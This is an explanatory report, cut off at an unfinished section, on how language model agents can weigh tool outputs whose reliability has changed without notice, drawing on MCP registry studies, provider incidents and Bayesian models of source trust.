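# How Language Model Agents Should Weight Tool Outputs Whose Reliability Has Silently Changed

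## What does it mean for a tool to lose reliability silently, and how often do tools change?

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model decides when to call other software and what to do with the result. Each piece of software it can call is a tool, such as a search engine, a database, a program that executes code, or a second language model. The agent's operator gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a short description and a set of arguments for each. When the model needs a fact it lacks, it writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments. The program runs the call and adds the result, called the tool output, to the model's input. The model then either makes another call or writes its answer.

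Suppose a building firm runs an agent that looks up its supplier's prices. A site manager asks for the price of a drill. The agent sends the product code to a price-lookup tool, which returns a price of 89 euros and a success code, and the agent passes the price on. This works well for a year. Then one night the job that copies new prices from the supplier's system into the tool's database stops running, and nobody notices. The tool keeps returning the prices from that night, in the usual format and with the usual success code. The agent still quotes 89 euros for the drill after its price has risen to 99.

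The *reliability* of a tool is the probability that its output is correct for the kind of question asked. A *silent change* is a change in that probability that neither the tool nor its description indicates. If the price tool had put a date next to each price, the agent could at least have seen that the data was old. A change counts as silent whether or not anyone meant to hide it, and the people who run the tool may be unaware of it themselves. The agent still has to decide how much weight to give the output, even though it looks the same on bad days as on good days.

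### Loud and quiet failures

The stale price is a quiet failure, meaning a well-formed, plausible output that is wrong. If the whole database had crashed, the failure would have been loud, because the tool would have returned an error message or no price.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) draws the line slightly differently. It separates signalled failures, where the status information around the content shows that the call failed, from unsignalled ones, where the status indicates success but the content is empty, truncated or corrupted. By that definition, a success code with an empty price field is unsignalled. This report still counts it as loud, because anyone who reads the output can see that the price is missing, whereas nothing in the output shows that the 89 euros is stale. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials,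 but did so for plausible wrong values in 58.8%.

A silent change alters how often individual quiet failures happen. A tool with a reliability of 0.95 returns a wrong output about once in twenty calls, and an agent that weights it at 0.95 has already allowed for that, so one wrong price is compatible with a tool that has not changed. The stale database is different because its errors share a cause and persist until somebody repairs the copying job. A second call might expose a random glitch, but here it returns 89 euros again.

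### Sudden, gradual and partial change

A tool's reliability can drop overnight. If a software update made the price tool read the wrong column of the supplier's file, nearly every output would be wrong from then on.

The frozen database stops updating suddenly, but its reliability declines gradually as the real prices move away from the stored ones. Suppose the supplier reprices a random 3% of its catalog every day. Then 97% of the stored prices are correct after one day, 81% after a week (0.97 to the seventh power) and 40% after thirty days.

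Real suppliers don't reprice products at random, though. They may reprice copper pipe every week and screwdrivers once a year. The change in the tool is then partial. It becomes useless for copper pipe within days but remains fine for screwdrivers for months. The definition of reliability refers to a kind of question because a tool that has changed partially has no single reliability that applies to every call.

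The average can hide this. Suppose the tool used to be right 98% of the time on all queries. After the freeze, it is right only 40% of the time on fast-moving goods, which make up a tenth of the agent's queries, and still right 98% of the time on the rest. Its overall reliability is then 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.922, so the tool will still look decent to an operator who spot-checks random calls.

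Such numbers are awkward to compare as probabilities, so the theory of evidence mostly uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| The price tool | Probability of a correct output | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the freeze | 0.98 | 49 to 1 | 3.89 |
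| After the freeze, averaged over all queries | 0.922 | 11.8 to 1 | 2.47 |
| After the freeze, fast-moving goods only | 0.40 | 2 to 3 | −0.41 |

Log-odds are zero when a claim is as likely to be true as false, positive above that point and negative below it. They are useful mainly because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. They also show that a small difference between high probabilities can be a large difference in odds. The average reliability fell by less than six percentage points, but the odds shrank to about a quarter of what they were. An agent that still puts the odds of a copper pipe price being correct at 49 to 1, when the true odds are 2 to 3, overstates them more than seventyfold. Giving a tool output more weight than its reliability warrants is *over-trust*, and an agent can slide into it after a silent change without altering its own behavior.

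### What the Model Context Protocol studies measured

How often this happens to real tools is hard to establish. Most of the evidence comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Programs that offer tools through MCP are called MCP servers, and each usually offers several tools. Anyone can publish a server in an official public registry, where agent software finds it by name. The registry has grown quickly. It listed 3,510 active servers at the end of April 2026, and by late October it held 49,562 records, some of them inactive.

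Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the full registry in August 2026, when it contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next on the three fields whose history the registry keeps: the server's description, its software packages, and the network address of any hosted copy. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one field. Kraishan counts a change as silent when the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. In the most worrying kind, which is fairly uncommon (370 cases, or 4.2%), the hosted address moved to a different host while the server's name stayed the same. The protocol does not notify clients that have already installed the server. Most of these moves are probably routine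 migrations, but nobody can tell a migration from a takeover by looking at the registry.

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because every rewritten description counts as a silent change, presumably including corrected typos. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had a rewritten description. The 4,547 servers that changed anything are 51% of those with several versions but only 21% of the registry. Among servers that changed at all, the median time from publication to the first change was zero days, which looks more like authors tidying up a new release than established tools becoming less reliable. However, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness in Kraishan's automated scan. The scan's precision was mediocre and the link is only a correlation, but it would fit the idea that frequent unannounced changes are a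 sign of careless maintenance.

A census compares published versions, so it gives little information about how many servers change in a given month. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the same registry for 89 days, from April 30 to July 28, 2026, using 120 snapshots that covered 19,099 servers. For each server in each snapshot, Bharti computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the server's record does. Among the 18,748 servers with at least ten observation intervals, 75.2% never changed. The 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes. About 11.9% of the servers present on a given starting date had a changed record within 30 days, and 3.3% had a changed description.

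A quarter of servers in the panel changed over three months, compared with half in the census. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the panel includes all the servers that published only one version. As a share of the whole registry, Kraishan's figure is 21%.

On a typical day, 1.47% of records in the panel changed. Compounding that rate, as with the 3% of repriced products above, predicts that 35.8% of servers will have changed after 30 days, three times what Bharti measured. The prediction is too high because compounding assumes that every server is equally likely to change each day, when in fact the same ones change repeatedly. A server that had changed in the first half of the window had a 31.2% chance of changing in the second half, compared with 4.4% for one that had not. New servers also change more often. In the one group that Bharti could follow through every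 week of age, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 by the tenth. An agent or operator who assumed a single rate of change for all tools would be too suspicious of the majority, which rarely change, and not suspicious enough of the rest.

Both studies can miss even a complete change to a tool, because the registry stores a short description of each server but no definitions of its individual tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined published code instead. It collected 515 servers with 9,273 historical versions and compared each server's first set of tools with its latest. Developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. These totals cover each server's full history, which varies in length, so they can't be converted into a monthly rate.

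The same study found in an experiment that a change can hurt an agent even when the tools still work. Liu and colleagues had a language model revise 123 real servers over several rounds, adding tools, altering parameters and rewording descriptions, with instructions to preserve the original functions. They then gave agents the same tasks on the old and new versions. After five rounds, the score of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, fell from 7.23 to 6.24 on a ten-point scale of task fulfillment. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city and found them all. From the revised description, it learned that another tool provided station codes, so it looked up codes, searched between a single pair of stations and missed the other trains,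 although the ticket tool returned nothing false. Because an interface change can hurt an agent without making the tool less reliable, the number of interface changes is a poor guide to how often reliability falls.

These studies also measure availability, and the results are poor. Liu and colleagues also tested hosted servers from 1,869 repositories on the platform Smithery once a week. The share that worked dropped from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start each of 400 randomly chosen, locally installed servers once, without repairs or credentials. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, 37.5% failed it, and most of the rest required credentials. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) probed 1,000 randomly chosen hosted servers on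 October 24, 2026 and again a month later. The number they could not reach rose from 40 to 119, but two dates are too few to distinguish a temporary outage at a large host from permanent closures.

All of those failures are loud, since an agent that calls a dead server gets an error. The MCP studies mostly measure interfaces and availability, not accuracy. The building firm's price tool would have passed all these checks, because it kept the same name, description and address and responded promptly. The figures also set no upper or lower limit on silent losses of reliability, because a server's entry can change weekly while its outputs stay correct, or stay the same while its outputs become wrong. Measuring accuracy would require someone to repeat calls and know the right answers. Repeating calls is not enough, because correct outputs can also vary. When *ProbeID* (2026) replayed calls to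 16 real servers, four gave varying outputs, including a weather server whose air-quality readings should vary.

### When the outputs themselves change

Better evidence on outputs exists for one kind of tool, language models that providers serve over the internet. Agents call these models to summarize documents, check work or answer specialist questions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. Each time, they sent the single letter "x" and requested one token, a word or word fragment, in reply. They also recorded the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the shift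 was at least twelve standard deviations above the endpoint's running average.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so a user might reasonably expect the product to stay the same. When asked about earlier suspected changes, the providers Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. This is good evidence that what runs behind a fixed name changes without notice, but it isn't evidence of lost accuracy. A provider may have fixed a bug, and at least one of the 37 was probably a cosmetic change in how the endpoint displays tokens.

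Accuracy did suffer in an incident at Anthropic in late summer 2025. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded a small percentage of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5, and its impact grew from August 29 until a fix in early September. A second bug overlapped with it. Anthropic later published a technical postmortem on "three bugs that intermittently degraded responses from Claude". According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the first was a routing error that affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31. The second was a server misconfiguration that corrupted the output of several models for periods between August 25 and September 2. The third was a compiler fault that affected the smaller model Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

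The problems were unintended and went undetected for weeks, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anthropic said that detailed reports from users helped it isolate the bugs. The change was gradual at first and then abrupt, but even in the worst hour the routing error affected only about 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. An agent that used Sonnet 4 as a tool that month would have called the same model name throughout. How far reliability fell is unknown, because the published figures count affected requests and not wrong answers, but they do give a rough lower limit for the routing error. If Sonnet 4 was normally right 95% of the time on some kind of question, and every misrouted request produced a wrong answer, its reliability in the worst hour would have been 0.84 × 0.95, or about 0.80.

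Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and this time the company measured a loss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, but it explained this in a message inside the product, so the change was not silent. The second change was a bug, introduced on March 26, that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The third was an instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added on April 16 after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop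 caused by that instruction.

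## How much should a single tool output count?

An agent usually has some relevant information before it calls a tool. For example, its language model has a rough idea from training of what a drill costs, and the conversation may contain further hints. The agent's *fallback* is what it would answer or do without the tool's output. If the agent knows the tool's reliability, Bayes' rule determines how far an output should move it from the fallback. Disagreements start when the agent doesn't know the reliability, because the output is then evidence about both the question and the tool.

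### A tool of known reliability

Take a question with K options, exactly one of which is right. The tool returns the right option with probability r, and when it errs, it is equally likely to return any of the K − 1 wrong ones. Suppose it returns B. That output has probability r if B is right and probability (1 − r)/(K − 1) if another option is right. Dividing the one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a report is if a claim is true than if it is false:

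likelihood ratio = (K − 1) × r/(1 − r)

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of B by (K − 1)r/(1 − r), so the log-odds of B rise by log((K − 1)r/(1 − r)). The relative probabilities of the other options don't change. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measures language models against the four-option version, log(3r/(1 − r)).

Suppose K is 4 and the agent gives A a probability of 0.7 and each of B, C and D a probability of 0.1. The tool returns B. At a reliability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 3 × 0.9/0.1 = 27. The odds of B were 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 27 makes them 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75. Other reliabilities give very different results:

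| Reliability of the tool | Likelihood ratio | Change in log-odds of B | New probability of B | New probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 57 | +4.04 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 27 | +3.30 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 7 | +1.95 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.40 | 2 | +0.69 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 1/3 | −1.10 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

A tool with a reliability of 0.25 is no more accurate than a random guess among four options, so its output should not change the agent's probabilities. Below 0.25, an output of B is evidence against B. The table also shows how much error a silent change can cause. If the agent still assumes a reliability of 0.98 after the true figure has dropped to 0.40, it will give B a probability of 0.94 instead of the correct 0.18.

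The answer flips from A to B at a reliability of 0.7, the same probability the agent first gave A. The two match whenever an agent gives its favorite answer a probability of p and spreads the rest evenly over the K − 1 rivals. Each rival then starts at (1 − p)/(K − 1). Multiplying by the likelihood ratio cancels the K − 1, so the rival the tool reports overtakes the favorite when r/(1 − r) > p/(1 − p), which simplifies to r > p. So no single level of reliability makes a tool good enough for every agent. A model that is right 60% of the time on some kind of question should adopt the answers of a tool with a reliability of 0.8, but a model that is right 90% of the time should keep its own.

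The reliability a tool needs to change the agent's answer also depends on how unevenly the agent spreads probability across the other answers. If the agent gives A a probability of 0.70, B 0.28, and C and D 0.01 each, a tool that returns B needs a reliability of only 0.45 to change the answer, while a tool that returns C needs 0.96.

All this assumes an agent that follows Bayes' rule. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive a threshold for any agent, whatever its habits. It depends on three accuracies: G is the agent's accuracy without the tool, P⁺ its accuracy after the tool returns a right answer, and P⁻ its accuracy after the tool returns a wrong one. As long as P⁺ is greater than P⁻, consulting the tool raises accuracy when

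r > (G − P⁻)/(P⁺ − P⁻)

An agent that copies every output has a P⁺ of 1 and a P⁻ of 0, so its threshold is G. If an agent is right 70% of the time alone, 95% after a right output and 40% after a wrong one, its threshold is 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55. For a stronger agent with accuracies of 90%, 98% and 60%, the threshold is 0.30/0.38, or about 0.79. A tool with a reliability of 0.65 therefore helps the weaker agent and harms the stronger one. Kawada and Kellis conclude that when the agent's competence varies from one side of the threshold to the other, no rule for when to consult a tool can be optimal if it is based only on the tool. Their derivation assumes that the agent's habits stay the same when the tool's reliability changes. This assumption fits a silent change, which the agent doesn't know about, though it would be strange for a well-informed agent.

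### When errors are systematic

Real tools seldom spread their errors evenly. The general formula, which Kawada and Kellis also give, compares the returned answer v with one particular rival y. The log-odds of v against y rise by

log(r/(1 − r)) − log ν

where ν is the share of the tool's errors that take the form v when y is the right answer. With even errors, ν is 1/(K − 1) and the earlier formula comes back.

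In the four-option example, suppose the tool always returns B when A is right and it errs, so ν is 1 for B against A. At a reliability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio between them is then 9 instead of 27. If the tool's other errors are still evenly spread, the probability of B ends at 0.54 and that of A at 0.42, and the reliability at which the answer flips rises from 0.70 to 0.875. The error pattern can also make an output count for more. If the tool almost never mistakes A for B, so that ν is 0.01, an output of B lowers the probability of A to 0.05 even at a reliability of 0.4.

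Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. If a faulty calculator returned random numbers, it would hardly ever return 137, so the output would be strong evidence that the answer is 137. But if its typical fault is a slip in the tens column, 137 is what it would return when the answer is 127.

This matters most for open-ended questions, where K is large. If a price can take a thousand values and errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones, an output from a tool with a reliability of 0.4 still multiplies the odds of the price it returns by 666. That is correct for a tool that fails by returning random numbers, but badly wrong for the building firm's price tool. Once the database has frozen, the tool returns 89 euros whether the real price has stayed at 89 or risen to 99. The likelihood ratio between those two prices is 1, so the output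 should not shift the agent's belief between them at all.

Errors that the tool shares with the agent do extra damage. Suppose the right answer is C, and the agent assigns probabilities of 0.5 to A, 0.3 to C, and 0.1 each to B and D. If the agent assumes the tool is 0.6 reliable, the tool's answer carries a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the tool wrongly returns B, A falls to 0.37 and B rises to 0.33, which gives the agent a reason to look further. If the tool instead makes the agent's own mistake and returns A, A rises to 0.82 and the agent sees no sign of a problem. Two language models trained on similar text could easily share mistakes, so a second model may be a poorer tool than its average accuracy suggests.

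Neither formula contains a term for how plausible the agent finds the returned answer. That plausibility is already in the starting odds, and an agent that also used it to shrink or inflate the output's weight would count it twice. (The language models that Kawada and Kellis measured gave their own starting odds less than full weight.)

### Learning reliability from checked outputs

Usually nobody hands the agent a value for r. The most solid way to estimate it uses *checked outputs*, meaning tool outputs whose correctness the agent or its operator later finds out. The standard method describes uncertainty about r with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two parameters, a and b, act like counts of right and wrong outputs that the agent has seen already. After s further right outputs and f wrong ones, the parameters become a + s and b + f, and the expected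 reliability is

(a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

Suppose an agent starts with a = 2 and b = 1, a mildly optimistic guess with a mean of 0.67. After 18 of 20 outputs prove right, its estimate rises to 20/23, or 0.87. To weight one new output, it can use this mean in the formula for known reliability, because the probability of a report is linear in r and so depends only on the mean. With four options, the likelihood ratio is 3 × 20/3 = 20.

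Errors in estimating a tool's reliability matter more when an agent relies on one output than on many. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, note that with plenty of independent evidence, beliefs converge on the truth even if the estimate of reliability is well off, provided it is correct about whether the source is better or worse than chance. An agent that looks up one price and passes it on has no other evidence to make up for a bad estimate.

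The Beta update treats reliability as constant, which is a serious weakness here. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) states this assumption openly when describing the method. Suppose a tool has been right in 980 of 1,000 checks, for an estimate of 0.979. If its reliability then falls to 0.40 and only four of the next ten checked outputs are right, the estimate drops only to 0.973. A long good record makes the agent slow to notice a change, which is why some methods discount old checks.

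von Sydow and colleagues also raise a more philosophical worry. Estimating reliability from outcomes presupposes that someone observes the outcomes without error, and one can ask what justifies trusting those observations. For an agent this is a practical problem, since whatever does the checking is often another tool. If a checker misjudges 5% of outputs at random, a tool with a reliability of 0.90 will appear to have one of 0.86. That is tolerable. A checker that reads from the same frozen database would pass every stale price.

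### Letting an implausible answer count against the tool

Most outputs never get checked, but an agent can still learn about a tool from whether its answers are believable. If a price tool returns 4 euros for a cordless drill, it makes sense to suspect the tool. People do much the same with each other. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants lowered their opinion of a source that made an unexpected claim. Philosophers have built two main Bayesian models of this effect.

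Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out their model in the book *Bayesian Epistemology*, whose chapter *Testimony* (2003) applies it to witnesses. A source is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and affirms the claim with probability a, whether or not the claim is true. The agent assigns probability h to the claim and a separate probability, often called its trust, to the source being reliable. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that one affirmative report always raises the agent's belief in the claim. The report raises the agent's trust if h is greater than a and lowers it if h is less than a, because a reliable source affirms the claim exactly when it is true, which has probability h, and an unreliable source affirms it with probability a.

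Tools are seldom perfect even on good days, so a softer version is more realistic. Suppose the tool is either good, with a reliability of 0.95, or bad, with a reliability of 0.5 on yes/no questions, which is no better than a coin. The agent gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and gives the tool a probability of 0.8 of being good. The tool contradicts A. There are four possible situations:

| Situation | Starting probability | Probability of the contrary output | Product | New probability |
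| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is right, tool is good | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.17 |
| A is right, tool is bad | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.42 |
| A is wrong, tool is good | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.36 |
| A is wrong, tool is bad | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.212, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The rows in which the tool is good add up to the agent's trust in the tool. After this one output, that trust has dropped from 0.80 to 0.53, and belief in A has dropped from 0.90 to 0.59. The most likely single explanation is now that A is right and the tool is broken. If the agent had started with no opinion on the question (a belief in A of 0.5), its trust in the tool would have stayed at 0.80.

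In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticizes Bovens and Hartmann's model for treating bad sources as random. This is a limitation because some bad sources, such as a stale database, are wrong but not random.

Erik Olsson's model replaces the two kinds of source with a distribution over reliabilities, from always right to always wrong. Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, calls this distribution a "trust function", and the agent uses its mean as r when updating its belief. With a Beta distribution, the agent updates its trust as if the report were a checked output, but uses its own updated belief in the report in place of a check. Suppose it starts with a = 2 and b = 1 and receives a report it had considered 10% likely to be true. Its belief in the report rises to 0.18. It then counts the report as 18% of a right output and 82% of a wrong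 one, which lowers its expected reliability for the source from 0.67 to 0.55. An actual check would have lowered it to 0.50 if the report was wrong, or raised it to 0.75 if the report was right.

Because this model includes sources that are always wrong, the agent takes a report of "yes" as evidence for "no" once expected reliability is below 0.5. This reversal cannot happen in the Bovens–Hartmann model.

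### Does this entrench mistakes?

An agent that grades its tools by its own beliefs will grade them wrongly when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose the agent from the table is mistaken about a whole class of yes/no questions and gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 each time. If a good tool correctly contradicts it on three of these questions, the agent's trust in the tool falls from 0.80 to 0.53, then to 0.24, then to 0.08. Wrong beliefs can just as easily raise an agent's trust in a faulty tool. If the building firm's agent remembers the figure of 89 euros from last month, the frozen database will match its memory, and the agent will trust the database more.

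*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) raised this objection with simulations, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) extended them to cover both models. Each simulated agent received ten reports on a single claim from a single source and updated its trust after each one. Other agents kept their trust fixed at 0.66. Averaged over thousands of runs, the agents that updated their trust were hardly more accurate than those that didn't. None of them learned to recognize a source that was systematically wrong. An agent that starts out mildly trusting can judge the source only by how consistent its reports are, so it can't distinguish consistently false reports from consistently true ones.

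In their 2024 paper, Hahn and her coauthors put such agents into communicating networks, and some groups split, with some members nearly certain that the claim was true and others nearly certain that it was false. Agents with fixed trust who did not communicate never split. Agents who updated their trust split even without communicating, although accuracy was their only goal, and communication made the splits worse.

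Part of the trouble is that the simulated agents took a shortcut, storing their new belief and their new trust as two separate numbers after each report. But the two depend on each other after a report. In the table above, if A is wrong, the tool is very probably good. Suppose the tool now contradicts A a second time, with errors that are independent from call to call. A full recalculation from both outputs raises trust from 0.53 to 0.60, because a coin-flipping tool would often have failed to repeat itself. The shortcut instead lowers trust to 0.48. Merdes and colleagues accept that only the full recalculation is properly Bayesian, but they doubt that real agents could remember every report and redo the calculation each time. A language model agent is better placed than most to do so if its earlier tool outputs are still in its input, but it is taking the shortcut if it stores only a trust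 score between sessions.

Henderson and Gebharter offer one defence of the Bovens–Hartmann model. In the model, the weight of a report on the claim depends on the agent's trust in the source and not on its prior belief in the claim, so two agents can diverge on the same evidence only if they trust their sources differently. In Henderson and Gebharter's example, Alice starts with 0.75 confidence in the claim and Bob with 0.25, and they receive one report for it and one against. Alice gives the supporting source a 0.6 chance of being reliable and the opposing source 0.4, while Bob reverses these figures. Alice's confidence rises to 0.87 and Bob's falls to 0.20, though neither has misread the evidence. This answers the charge that evidence is bent to fit prior opinion in the model. But Henderson and Gebharter set aside repeated reports from one source. In that case prior opinion does affect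 the weight, because disbelieving one output lowers the agent's trust in the source, and so the weight of its next output.

Olsson goes further and argues that the splitting can be rational. *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* (Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel, 2018) had found it under a broad range of conditions and questioned whether such agents are fully rational. Olsson replies that it results from judging sources by how well their reports fit the agent's expectations while allowing that the sources may be biased, and that an agent can coherently do both. He adds that a group may gain from it on average. In one of his cases, two agents give a true claim probabilities of 0.10 and 0.75. After hearing a truthful source repeatedly, they end up near 0 and near 1, which raises their average belief in the truth from 0.425 to about 0.5. But the first agent is now nearly certain that the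 true claim is false, so the average gain doesn't help anyone who relies on that agent. The operator of a tool-using agent also needs right answers, which coherence doesn't ensure.

The most useful reply is that the strategy can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough, although it fails systematically in unfavorable conditions. Merdes (2018) summarizes the results this way in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the published code for the original simulations. But when Merdes and colleagues gave their agents the true base rate of the claim, trust became better calibrated while accuracy improved much less. Where the base rate was extreme and the source very good, Olsson's agent did worse than one with fixed trust because it practically ignored the reports. In the strategy's favor, von Sydow and colleagues found that communicating agents who updated their trust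 got closer to the truth early on, before the fixed-trust agents caught up. They admit that they could not fully agree on how to interpret this.

The dispute depends largely on whether the agent's confidence is well calibrated. If answers that the agent holds at 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly contradict a tool three times in a row only once in a thousand times, so losing trust after three contradictions is usually correct. One test of calibration is whether the agent's trust moves in a predictable direction. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* explains that predictable polarization is irrational on standard Bayesian assumptions, because an agent that can foresee which way its opinion will move should have moved already. The agent in the table passes this test. It expects a contradiction with probability 0.212, which would lower its trust to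 0.53, and agreement with probability 0.788, which would raise it to 0.87, so its expected trust is still 0.80. If an operator finds that an agent's trust in a tool drifts steadily in one direction while the tool's checked reliability stays the same, the agent's confidence is poorly calibrated.

The simulations are also harsher than an agent's usual situation, because they concern one claim that nobody ever settles. An agent asks a tool many different questions, and someone can look up at least a few of the answers.

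### When a check is worth its cost

A check can be worthwhile because it corrects the answer at hand. Suppose the agent could phone the supplier and learn the true price of the drill, at a cost of 4 euros in staff time, and that a wrong quote costs the firm the 10-euro difference. If the price tool is working, with a reliability of 0.98, the expected loss from an unchecked quote is 20 cents, so the call is not worth making. For fast-moving goods after the freeze, with a reliability of 0.40, the expected loss is 6 euros, so the call is worth making. For an order of forty drills, the expected loss is 8 euros even if the tool is working, so the call is again worth making. In general, a check that reveals the truth is worth making when it costs less than the probability of an error times the loss from an error.

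Many checks show only whether the returned answer is right. In the four-option example at a reliability of 0.9, the agent would answer B and be right 75% of the time. Falling back on A when a check rules out B adds 19 percentage points of accuracy, rather than the 25 the agent would gain if the check showed the right answer.

Information that cannot change the answer has no value for the current decision. The same agent, starting at 0.7 for A, will answer A whatever a tool with a reliability of 0.6 returns. Calling a tool with a reliability of 0.9 raises its accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9. Kawada and Kellis use as their benchmark a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never lowers a Bayesian agent's expected payoff. That guarantee no longer holds when the agent is wrong about the tool's reliability. If it assumes a reliability of 0.98 when the true value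 is 0.40, it adopts every output, and its accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

Checking an output also helps the agent on later questions, because it learns about the tool's reliability. In the yes/no example, trust was 0.53 after the contrary output. It rises to 0.88 if a check shows that the tool was right, and falls to 0.29 if the check shows that A was right. Suppose the agent faces a hundred more questions on which its fallback is right 70% of the time. Without the check, the tool's expected reliability is 0.74, so the agent keeps following it and gets about 74 right. With the check, the agent follows the tool if it passed and uses the fallback otherwise, and gets an expected 78 right. Those four or so additional right answers are on top of the benefit for the question it checked. An agent that has just begun using a tool, or has just seen a surprising output, should therefore check more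 than the current question alone would justify. The gain is smaller if the tool's reliability can change again during the next hundred questions.

Some checks take almost no work. The last digit of 4 × 28 + 15 has to be 7, so 138 must be wrong, and seeing this doesn't require redoing the multiplication. Kawada and Kellis call such a test a certificate and rate it by the share of the tool's wrong outputs that it rejects. If a tool has a reliability of 0.90 and a certificate catches 80% of its errors, an output that passes is right with probability 0.90/(0.90 + 0.02), or 0.98. The share depends on how the tool fails. Checking the last digit catches about nine in ten random errors but misses 137, and it catches nothing if the calculator's errors are always in the tens digit. A stale price would pass any test of format or plausible range, so catching it requires comparing it with the supplier's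 current list.

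## How quickly can anyone learn that a tool has changed?

The Beta update gives every checked output the same weight, however old it is. Suppose the agent starts with a = 2 and b = 1, as before, and 95 of its first 100 checks on a tool come back correct. The tool then breaks and is right only half the time. After ten more checks, five of them errors, the agent's estimate of the tool's reliability is 102/113, or about 0.90, which is 40 percentage points too high. If half the checks continue to find errors, the estimate takes about 350 checks after the break to fall to 0.6.

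### Forgetting old checks

The simplest fix is to multiply the old counts by a number slightly below 1, called the forgetting factor, before adding each new check. With a factor of 0.9, the checks from before the break keep about 35% of the total weight after ten new ones (0.9 to the tenth power). If 95% of the old checks passed and 50% of the new ones do, the estimate falls to about 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.5, or 0.66.

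Discounting old checks makes the estimate noisier while the tool's reliability is stable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole record never has more weight than ten fresh checks. If the tool's reliability stays at 0.95, a single error lowers the estimate from 0.95 to 0.855, and the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for a plain average of 100 checks. A factor of 0.99 cuts the standard deviation to 0.015, but the estimate is still 0.91 ten checks after the tool's reliability changes and takes about 105 checks to reach 0.66.

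Psychologists express the same rule as moving the estimate, after each check, by a fixed fraction of the gap between the result and the estimate. They call that fraction the learning rate, and it equals one minus the forgetting factor. According to *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, the best learning rate depends on how quickly the tracked quantity fluctuates and how noisily the learner observes it. Faster fluctuation calls for a higher rate and noisier observation for a lower one, but the two are easy to confuse because both produce surprising errors. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* treats them as two unknowns that an efficient learner has to estimate together. For example, errors from a tool that has always been right 70% of the time call for a low learning rate, while the same number of errors from a tool that used to be right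 95% of the time calls for a high one.

### A tool with two hidden states

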